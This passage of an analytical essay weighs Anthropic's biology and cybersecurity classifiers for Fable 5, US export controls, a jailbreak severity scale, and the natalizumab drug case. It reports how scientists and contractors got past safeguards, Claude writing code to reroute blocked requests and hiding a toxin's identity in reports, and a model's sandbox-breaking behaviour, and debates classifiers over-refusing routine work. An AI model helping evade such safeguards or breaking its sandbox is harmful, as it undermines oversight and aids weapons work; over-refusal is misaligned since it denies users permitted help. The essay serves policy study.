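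On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, got comments on it from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 would now usually answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and could help doctors and nurses with more of their work.

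Such a large recovery from two months' work suggests that the rush to launch caused much of the original loss. Sharma and colleagues had already found in 2025 that a classifier needs a good description of what to allow.

Anthropic published no matching figure for dangerous requests, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The classifier became better at distinguishing harmless biology from dual-use biology, which helps harmless users without helping attackers. Anthropic also reduced the safety margin, which lets through whatever dangerous requests the old margin was catching. The 85% fall in fallbacks is compatible with almost any mixture of these two changes, so without a figure for dangerous requests, nobody outside the company can work out how much protection Anthropic gave up for the gain in usefulness.

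The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks equally, so it does not mean that the harm to scientists fell by 85%. The easiest fallbacks to remove were those on everyday questions, where users had lost least. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

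Anthropic said it would close this gap through vetted access to its most capable models. The programme it had outlined at the June launch was to start with a small number of researchers, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

### Scientists who evaded the controls

In September, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using its models for work that could have helped develop biological weapons. These cases are the best argument for blocking research that looks ordinary. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The cases date from before the end of August 2026, and none involved Fable or Mythos.

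In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where the company doesn't offer its models, and banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and rerouted the platform's biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the job as reducing over-refusal.

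A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. This case is the clearest evidence that steering people to a weaker model can reduce a hazard even when it doesn't stop them.

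The classifiers stopped little or nothing in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system. The project concerned weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built the classifiers on these models to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were skilled and were studying new substances.

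The cases give one important reason for a broader block. Scientists with links to state or military programmes disguised their locations to get this help, and a narrow filter let much of their work through. A model that speeds up experts would have been more useful to them than the models they used.

They also show how much a block can fail to prevent. The chikungunya platform switched to other companies' models, and the availability of those models reduces the uplift that a block can prevent. In August, Fable 5 was passing blocked biology requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the smallpox-family application, so the block on Fable 5 prevents only the extra harm that Fable 5 could do beyond Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much assistance, but an hour's work on a full experimental plan is not negligible.

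It is also unclear why none of the five cases involved Fable 5. The block may have worked, or the researchers may never have tried the model, which was available for less than three months of the period.

### Doubts about the judgement behind the block

A broad precautionary block depends on Anthropic's private judgement of the danger. Outsiders have found reasons to doubt that judgement, though not all of them think the company is too cautious.

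In August Anthropic published a risk report that reworded its threshold for new weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company says its models may significantly help such groups, so they may already meet the old wording, but it judges that they don't meet the new one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) calls the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can order an outside review of the report, had not done so.

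Anthropic may be both underestimating the hazard, as this criticism suggests, and blocking too much, as the disease modeller complains. A company can block thousands of harmless questions and still misjudge the dangerous ones, and outsiders have no independent estimate to check its judgment against. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues for outside review of the most powerful models.

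Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of a biological weapon or will within two to three years. But the experts saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The older, narrow classifiers were designed for roughly that threat, so the survey supports keeping them more than it supports extending the block to professional research.

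From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where it pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them, often without screening that would have stopped even a novice with bad intentions.

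When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search the transcripts for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other gaps like this now seemed more likely.

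Anthropic had closed this gap before Fable 5 came out, so the contractors did not provide a way around the June block. But in a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers.

These failures weaken the case for a very wide safety margin, because a classifier can stop only the requests that pass through it. Anthropic thinks a determined attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor before April 2026. If so, blocking questions about mitochondria on the public service would have done little to stop that attacker. Closing such gaps barely affects harmless users, so it is a much better option than widening the margin.

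### The missing number

Of every 100,000 biology requests that the launch classifier would have blocked, the new one introduced by the August change allows about 85,000. Under the break-even rule, allowing them is right if the harm from the dangerous requests among them is smaller than the benefit to the other users, so judging the change requires knowing how large each is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless user loses $1 on average by getting the weaker model's answer. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and that each death counts as a $10 million loss, for a total of $1 trillion. *H* is then $1 trillion multiplied by the chance that one dangerous answer from Fable 5 leads to a catastrophe that the weaker model and its rivals would not have made possible.

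| Chance that one dangerous answer leads to catastrophe | *H* | Keep blocking if the dangerous share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | $100 | about 1 in 100 |

Nobody knows which row is right. *H* is the same for the launch classifier and the August one, so at any given *H*, the choice between them depends on what share of the released requests were dangerous. If none of the 85,000 released requests were dangerous, the wider margin had protected nobody and the August change was right at any value of *H*. If even one was dangerous, the change was a mistake unless *H* was below about $85,000.

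The contractor exchanges come closest to a public measurement of this share. Excluding transcripts from Anthropic's staff and the testers, the search flagged about one transcript for every two million exchanges, and none of those was clear misuse. That suggests a very low share, but it is a poor guide to Fable 5. The contractors were doing paid tasks, most of their conversations were short, and most of the models they used were weaker. The 133 million exchanges also covered every subject, but the relevant share is among borderline biology requests. The search looked for openly harmful content, so it could also have missed people who disguised what they were doing.

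The August change was probably right for everyday questions. Somebody asking what a blood test means is very unlikely to be dangerous, and even an attacker would gain little from Fable 5's answer. The main risk is that attackers learn to make dangerous requests look like these. Anthropic could measure that risk by running the same attacks against both classifiers and publishing how many got through each.

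Professional research is harder to judge because both the harm from a weaker answer and the risk of a full one are greater. If the weaker answer costs a scientist $100 instead of $1, then on the figures in the first row of the table, Anthropic should block only when more than about one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The September cases suggest that the share is higher in virology and toxin research than in everyday biology, but they don't show whether it is one in 100,000 or one in 100. Knowing more about the sender would help more than analysing the request more closely, which is why Anthropic has a programme for verified life scientists. If the company has checked a virologist's identity and laboratory, the probability of danger could be low enough to justify an answer that would be reckless to give to everyone.

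## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks and the US export controls

Anthropic itself decided how much of Fable 5's biology capability to give up. In cybersecurity, the US government intervened three days after the launch, and the public lost access to the whole model for nearly three weeks. The model returned with a stricter filter, but Anthropic and the government never agreed in public on how much danger the first filter had allowed.

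### From launch to suspension and back

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. In the month before, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It also gave the cybersecurity classifiers a much wider safety margin than in any earlier release. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a program, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised broader concerns about advanced models with US officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic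 suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans using Fable 5 and the defenders it trusted most, who had access to Mythos 5.

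The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique and doesn't measure how many other dangerous requests the classifier stopped. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but did not say how large it was.

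### How much hazard the controls removed

Anthropic argues against the controls on the grounds that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing. It tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report, and several less capable ones could identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. If Anthropic is right, the uplift and *H* were both close to zero for these requests.

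This is strong evidence of what the researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what else the technique could have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart and allowed only routine defensive work. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The government has given its reasons only in outline. It did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had not disclosed its reason or legal basis either. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that in the letter, which Reuters obtained, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia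 could exploit the models.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of the department, assesses such risks. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a controlled product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it.

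These statements are about the danger of the whole model, while Anthropic's tests measured what one bypass added, so both sides could be right. A harmless bypass can still be a warning, because a foreign intelligence service with more time and skill might find a worse one and get access to the model's full ability to attack computer systems. On that view, the relevant *H* is the harm an unguarded Mythos 5 could do, multiplied by the chance that somebody breaks the filter completely.

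But a narrow bypass is only weak evidence that a complete one exists. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in narrow ways, and that almost all new releases would stop if models were recalled whenever a narrow bypass was found. If everyone already expects narrow bypasses, finding one shouldn't change the estimate of the danger much. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old ones were too weak to be allowed.

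The suspension gave up more useful capability relative to the hazard it removed than any other measure in this episode, because it blocked every request, including requests for recipes. In the earlier worked example, blocking everything made sense only if one dangerous answer was worse than refusing about ten million harmless requests. The danger from a broken Mythos 5 might conceivably be that large, but the government has not published an estimate.

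If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the July classifier that blocked it prevented almost no harm and deprived programmers of some useful help, so it was not worthwhile as a security measure. Most users were still better off with the classifier if the alternative was no Fable 5.

### Four classes of request

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four classes by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

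| Class | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
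| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing activity logs | Allow; any block is an error |

Defenders use much of what the first two classes contain. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but thinks these techniques help attackers far more. Security professionals routinely do high-risk work. For example, a company may hire a tester to break into its network, and the tester's requests look just like an attacker's.

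Finding vulnerabilities appears in two classes because Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but thought it beneficial for the model to find and fix the rest. This definition of the hazard is sensible because it counts only uplift, but it is very hard to enforce. A classifier would need to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find before the model has found it. When somebody asks for a check of 10,000 lines of code, nobody knows whether the code contains an obvious mistake, a subtle one or none. A classifier that can't tell easy searches from difficult ones has to block many of the easy ones too, which helps explain why Anthropic blocked so much of the low-risk class.

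### A scale for bypasses

Anthropic published a draft scale for judging bypasses alongside the four classes, and was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Whoever assesses a bypass scores it on four tests:

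1. *Capability gain* is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
2. *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
3. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
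4. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total of the four scores determines the level. An assessor can raise the result, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. A bypass that is ten times as useful to an attacker and ten times as easy to obtain would then count as a hundred times as dangerous.

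The first test is capability gain. If a bypass provides none, the assessment stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in open-source software that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. It would be less serious if a present-day model found the same flaw through a bypass, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

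If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, that bypass would also be rated CJS-0, and a government using the scale would have had no reason to act on it. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a damaging dispute in which it had argued that the bypass gave the government no reason to act, so the scale will be more credible if governments and rival developers adopt it.

As noted earlier, measuring hazard against other tools can let the total risk keep growing through small additions. This problem is less serious for software flaws because people can fix them. Once a company has installed the fix for Log4Shell, no model can help an attacker use that flaw against it. Defenders can therefore use a new flaw-finding tool to reduce the hazard it creates, but they can't do the same for a biological virus that a model helped to design.

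### The defenders' objection

Three days after the order, roughly 100 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to reverse it. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). One signatory was Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities.

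Moussouris also objected to the filter that replaced the ban. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the daily work of defence is routine coding and debugging, where the new classifier makes more mistakes. Most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models or GPT-5.5, which she says would find the same flaws. She regards the flaws themselves as the danger, and stopping a model from looking for them does not remove them from the software.

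Moussouris compares the blocks to two older export controls. In the 1990s the US treated strong encryption as a munition, so web browsers and services shipped with weak encryption, which made it easy for attackers to steal data. Later, an international agreement to control "intrusion software" would, as first written, have required licences to share information urgently during a cyberattack. She helped renegotiate it.

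The comparison with encryption works well for finding and fixing flaws, which mainly makes systems safer, but less well for writing exploits. Strong encryption protects the person who uses it, whereas an exploit protects people only after a defender uses it to find or demonstrate a weakness and someone repairs that weakness. Moussouris asks Anthropic to remove only the blocks most likely to obstruct defenders or add heavily to computing costs.

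She also worries that every US developer is now under pressure to filter too much to avoid a similar order. Kessler's testimony partly supports her. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the process the president set out in June. Under that process, developers voluntarily share models with the government before release. If a government punishes developers for letting a dangerous request through but not for blocking a thousand harmless ones, they have a reason to block too much.

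How much work defenders lost is unknown, because no measurement of lost hours or unfixed flaws has come to light. The evidence consists of individual complaints, mostly from the days after launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, said Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. It also reports that Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. When Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, used Fable 5 for routine work on responding to attacks, the work was rerouted to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article that longform.social reposted. A security team quoted by SecurityBrief US reported that terms central to its work, such as "CVE" (the label for a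 publicly catalogued vulnerability), frequently triggered this fallback.

These complaints show that the launch classifier often flagged requests for their subject rather than for any danger in them. They don't show how much users lost, which, as in biology, depended on how much worse Opus 4.8 was at the task.

### Why a delay might help

The best reply to Moussouris is that attackers who use other models don't get the same help. Anthropic tested three of its models with their cybersecurity safeguards off. In one test, the models had to find a flaw in open-source software and turn it into an attack. In another, they had to write working exploits from known crashes in an old version of Firefox that lacked some of its usual defences.

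| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a flaw in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Attempts that took control of that software's execution | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |

The three models were equally good at finding flaws but differed widely in how well they could exploit them. An attacker limited to something like Opus 5 would still succeed often, but would miss many of the exploits that Mythos could write. All three models come from one company, so the results don't show how far behind its rivals were.

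The delay matters because repair is slow. Jeff Williams, who founded the software-security organisation OWASP, says in Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) that AI is making the discovery of flaws an industrial activity while "most organizations still remediate at human speed". In October, when it announced a programme to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) wrote that vulnerabilities were easier to find than ever but that the work so far had not reduced the risk enough. If thousands of known flaws remain unrepaired, a public tool that quickly turns flaws into attacks helps attackers more than another tool for finding flaws helps defenders. Holding back the attack tool gives defenders time to catch up, until a rival releases something as good.

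This reply justifies blocking exploits, but not blocking secure coding, debugging or writing fixes, because defenders can use the extra time only if they can repair things quickly. Moussouris is right about those tasks, all of which Anthropic itself classifies as benign.

Attacking a system to test it is a harder case. A tester who can't write an exploit may struggle to persuade a company that a flaw is urgent, but a criminal could use the same exploit. Anthropic mainly handles this by vetting the people who get access. It has also begun giving defenders the model's results without letting them use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less chance to steer the model towards harm.

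### What changed with Fable 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the drop partly to a rule change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities, though it is still not allowed to develop exploits for them.

This part of the improvement came from a changed judgement about what is hazardous. Anthropic began allowing a kind of request it had previously blocked, which didn't require the classifier to get better at telling attackers from defenders. Everyone who makes that kind of request benefits, including attackers.

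Suppose the old filter blocked 100 requests. Of these, 40 asked the model to search source code for flaws, 50 were ordinary programming requests blocked by mistake, and 10 asked for exploits. Allowing searches for flaws removes 40 blocks without making the filter more accurate. If better detection also clears 20 of the 50 mistakes, the total falls by 60%, but only a third of that fall comes from better detection. Anthropic did not give the real proportions.

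The baseline may also make the 60% figure look more impressive than it is. Elsewhere, the same announcement describes the 60% as the fall in interventions per session in Claude Code compared with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those were the July safeguards, some of the gain only reversed the extra mistakes that Anthropic had accepted to end the export controls.

Some of the improvement seems to come from better detection. Anthropic took a sample of real cybersecurity sessions and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, although more than Opus 5. Anthropic never meant to block secure coding and repairs, so a change in the rules can't easily explain the drop.

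Anthropic also published a test on harmful examples, which it did not do for the August biology change. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all of them. That is reassuring about exploits and malicious software, but the test can't measure how much risk the new rule adds, because the examples came from categories that Anthropic still blocks.

Whether the new judgement is right depends on how much Fable adds to an attacker's ability to find flaws. In the open-source test, Opus 5, which already let everyone search source code, found flaws as often as Mythos 5.1, which suggests that Fable adds very little. Blocking the search on Fable would therefore have inconvenienced defenders while attackers used Opus. This extends the reasoning about Log4Shell, a single flaw, to the whole activity of searching source code for flaws.

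The evidence from November supports the opposite conclusion. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Anthropic had said in July that it wanted to keep this kind of discovery away from the public.

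Anthropic had changed its rule by September. Fable 5.1 may search human-readable source code for flaws, but not the compiled binaries that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can distinguish source code from binaries much more easily than it can estimate how hard a flaw is to find. But anyone can download the source code of open-source software, including the library that contained Log4Shell, so the new rule does not stop attackers from searching the programs that many companies share.

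### The position in late 2026

In October, Anthropic said in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models still "block most cyber work". This had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A user who switches to a less careful company is also no longer covered by Anthropic's safeguards, so blocking too much can reduce the benefit of the blocks.

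Anthropic loosened the blocks again in Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. In early testing, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If this figure and the September one are comparable, the block rate would be about 16% of Fable 5's. They may not be, since the tests covered different models and products.

Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for exploits and for attacks meant to test a system's defences, and Opus 4.8 still answers those requests instead. The drop in capability was small in June, when Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next-best public model. By November the company had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a defender whose request was blocked got an answer from a model two releases behind. Keeping the old fallback limits what attackers can get, but as Fable improves, users who are blocked by mistake lose more capability.

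## Natalizumab: a medicine withdrawn and then allowed back

Drug regulators also have to decide how much benefit to give up to avoid a danger, and they usually have better measurements than AI developers do. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a useful case because its exchange rate between benefit and danger improved greatly while the drug stayed the same. It treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. Many patients relapse repeatedly and become more disabled over time. Natalizumab prevented most relapses but caused a devastating brain infection in a few patients.

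### Withdrawal and return

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab in November 2004. In one of the main trials, described in *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006), 627 patients received the drug and 315 a placebo. Natalizumab cut the relapse rate at one year by 68%. Over two years, 17% of the patients on the drug had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29% of those on placebo.

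The infection is progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, or PML. The JC virus, which most people catch in childhood without noticing, causes PML almost exclusively in people with weakened immune systems. In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec (now Biogen), withdrew natalizumab after three trial patients developed PML, two of whom died.

Nobody knew whether other patients had the infection. *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that researchers re-examined 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials. They referred 44 suspicious cases to an independent committee, which confirmed only the original three. That put the risk at about one in 1,000 for patients treated for an average of 18 months.

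By these figures, for every 1,000 patients treated, natalizumab spared about 120 from lasting worsening over two years and caused PML in about one. This overstates the drug's advantage, because the figures compare it with a placebo, and most patients would otherwise have taken another medicine. But natalizumab was about twice as effective as the available medicines at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. The estimated PML rate was based on only three cases, so the true rate could have been anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

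The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring the drug back, and the agency agreed in June. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged more patients would die. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* lists the conditions. Doctors were to prescribe natalizumab only to patients who had not done well on other MS treatments or could not tolerate them. They were to prescribe it on its own, since other drugs that weaken the immune system might add to the risk. Patients, doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres all had to register with a programme called TOUCH. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting and regular check-ups afterwards.

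These rules already sorted patients crudely, by reserving the drug for people who would lose most without it. That raised the benefit per patient treated, but the rules could do much less to reduce the danger because, as the FDA told patients, "No one can predict who will get PML."

### The same drug with better sorting

Within six years, doctors could predict the risk fairly well. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012) reported 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. The risk was higher in patients who had antibodies showing past infection with the JC virus, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, or had been on natalizumab for more than two years.

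| Patients | PML cases per 1,000 | Patients spared lasting worsening per PML case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated by February 2012 | 2.1 | 57 |
| No JC virus antibodies | 0.09 or fewer | at least 1,300 |
| All three risk factors | 11.1 | 11 |

The last column divides the trial's 120 patients per 1,000 by the PML rate. It assumes the drug works equally well in each group, and it undercounts the benefit to the highest-risk patients, who had taken natalizumab for longer than the trial lasted. Even so, the gap between the groups is far too large for these simplifications to explain.

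Suppose 10,000 patients want the drug. If doctors can't tell which patients are at higher risk of PML, treating them all spares 1,200 from lasting worsening and causes 21 cases of PML, while refusing them all prevents those cases but loses the whole benefit. Practical Neurology's *Tysabri and MS* (2012) reports that 54.9% of MS patients have antibodies. With a test, doctors could treat only the 4,510 patients without them. That would spare about 540 people and cause less than half a case of PML on average, keeping 45% of the benefit with 2% of the harm.

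Doctors don't have to refuse the other 5,490 either. Treating them would lead to about 20 cases of PML and spare 660 people, or 32 people spared per case, a trade some patients would gladly accept. Robert Fox, a neurologist at the Cleveland Clinic, called natalizumab "a different drug for different patients". He told Practical Neurology that the risk of PML in the first year is extremely low for everyone, and that many patients with antibodies decide to change drugs after 18 to 24 months.

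This is like moving from model A to model B in the earlier comparison of two refusing models. A stricter rule for all patients would have denied treatment to more of them, whereas the test lets doctors keep most of the safety of a strict rule and much of the benefit of a loose one.

Later tests sorted patients more finely by measuring their antibody levels. *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes* cites a six-year PML risk of 1.6 per 1,000 for patients with a low level and 8.5 per 1,000 for those with a medium level.

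In practice, improvement was slower than the table suggests was possible. The antibody result was added to the US prescribing information in January 2012, according to Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues' *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016* (2016). But *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* found only a modest fall in PML over nearly four years of testing antibody levels. In the United States, the incidence rose until 2015 and then held steady until 2023, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri*.

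One reason is that a test helps only if somebody acts on it. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* reports that some doctors did not test for antibodies and criticizes the programme for not making them report the result. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation* compared patients who stopped the drug with those who stayed on it, and found that these decisions depended less on measured risk than expected and more on the personal views of patients and neurologists. Test results also go out of date. Biogen's *Safety considerations* says that 3% to 8% of patients without antibodies develop them each year, so doctors have to keep testing.

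Estimates of the average risk also changed considerably. In 2009, Practical Neurology reported a Biogen Idec executive's estimate of 1.2 per 10,000, about a seventeenth of the 2012 figure. Many patients counted in 2009 had probably not taken the drug long enough to reach the dangerous period. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, a later review, gives a worldwide rate of 4.08 per 1,000 and a survival rate of 70% to 75% among those infected.

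### The FDA's benefit-risk framework

US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective. Since every drug can do harm, the FDA takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its reviewers now set out that judgement in a standard table, which the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains. The table has a row each for the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. In each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons.

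The framework came into use after natalizumab's return, but the 2006 decision fits it easily.

| Row | Evidence in 2006 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | MS often causes lasting disability | How fast a given patient will get worse |
| Current treatments | About half as good at preventing relapses | Which patients they will fail |
| Benefit | 68% fewer relapses, less disability | Whether the effect lasts beyond two years |
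| Risk and risk management | About one PML case per 1,000, usually fatal or disabling | Risk of longer treatment; whether check-ups catch PML in time |

The framework has some general rules about when reviewers should be lenient, but no formula or fixed weights. The FDA accepts more danger, and more uncertainty about the danger, when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative. It accepts less for mild conditions with several treatments, or for preventive medicines given to healthy people. It can approve a drug for a subgroup even if the risks outweigh the benefits in the wider population.

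It can also refuse a drug that some informed patients would choose to take. The guidance gives the example of a drug with a modest or very variable benefit and serious, irreversible side effects that doctors can't predict. In 2006, natalizumab had the unpredictable side effect, but its benefit was large.

A judgement expressed only in words is hard to check for consistency. In December 2025 the FDA refused tolebrutinib, a drug for a progressive form of MS, because it can damage the liver. In *Tolebrutinib liver safety*, Giovannoni (2026) asks the agency to reconsider. He helped run the drug's main trial and declares other conflicts of interest. By his account, six of the 2,958 people who took the drug had a potentially fatal kind of liver injury, and one of them died after a transplant. The FDA acknowledged that nobody had died or needed a transplant after weekly liver tests began, but judged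 that the remaining risk would be unacceptable in a larger population.

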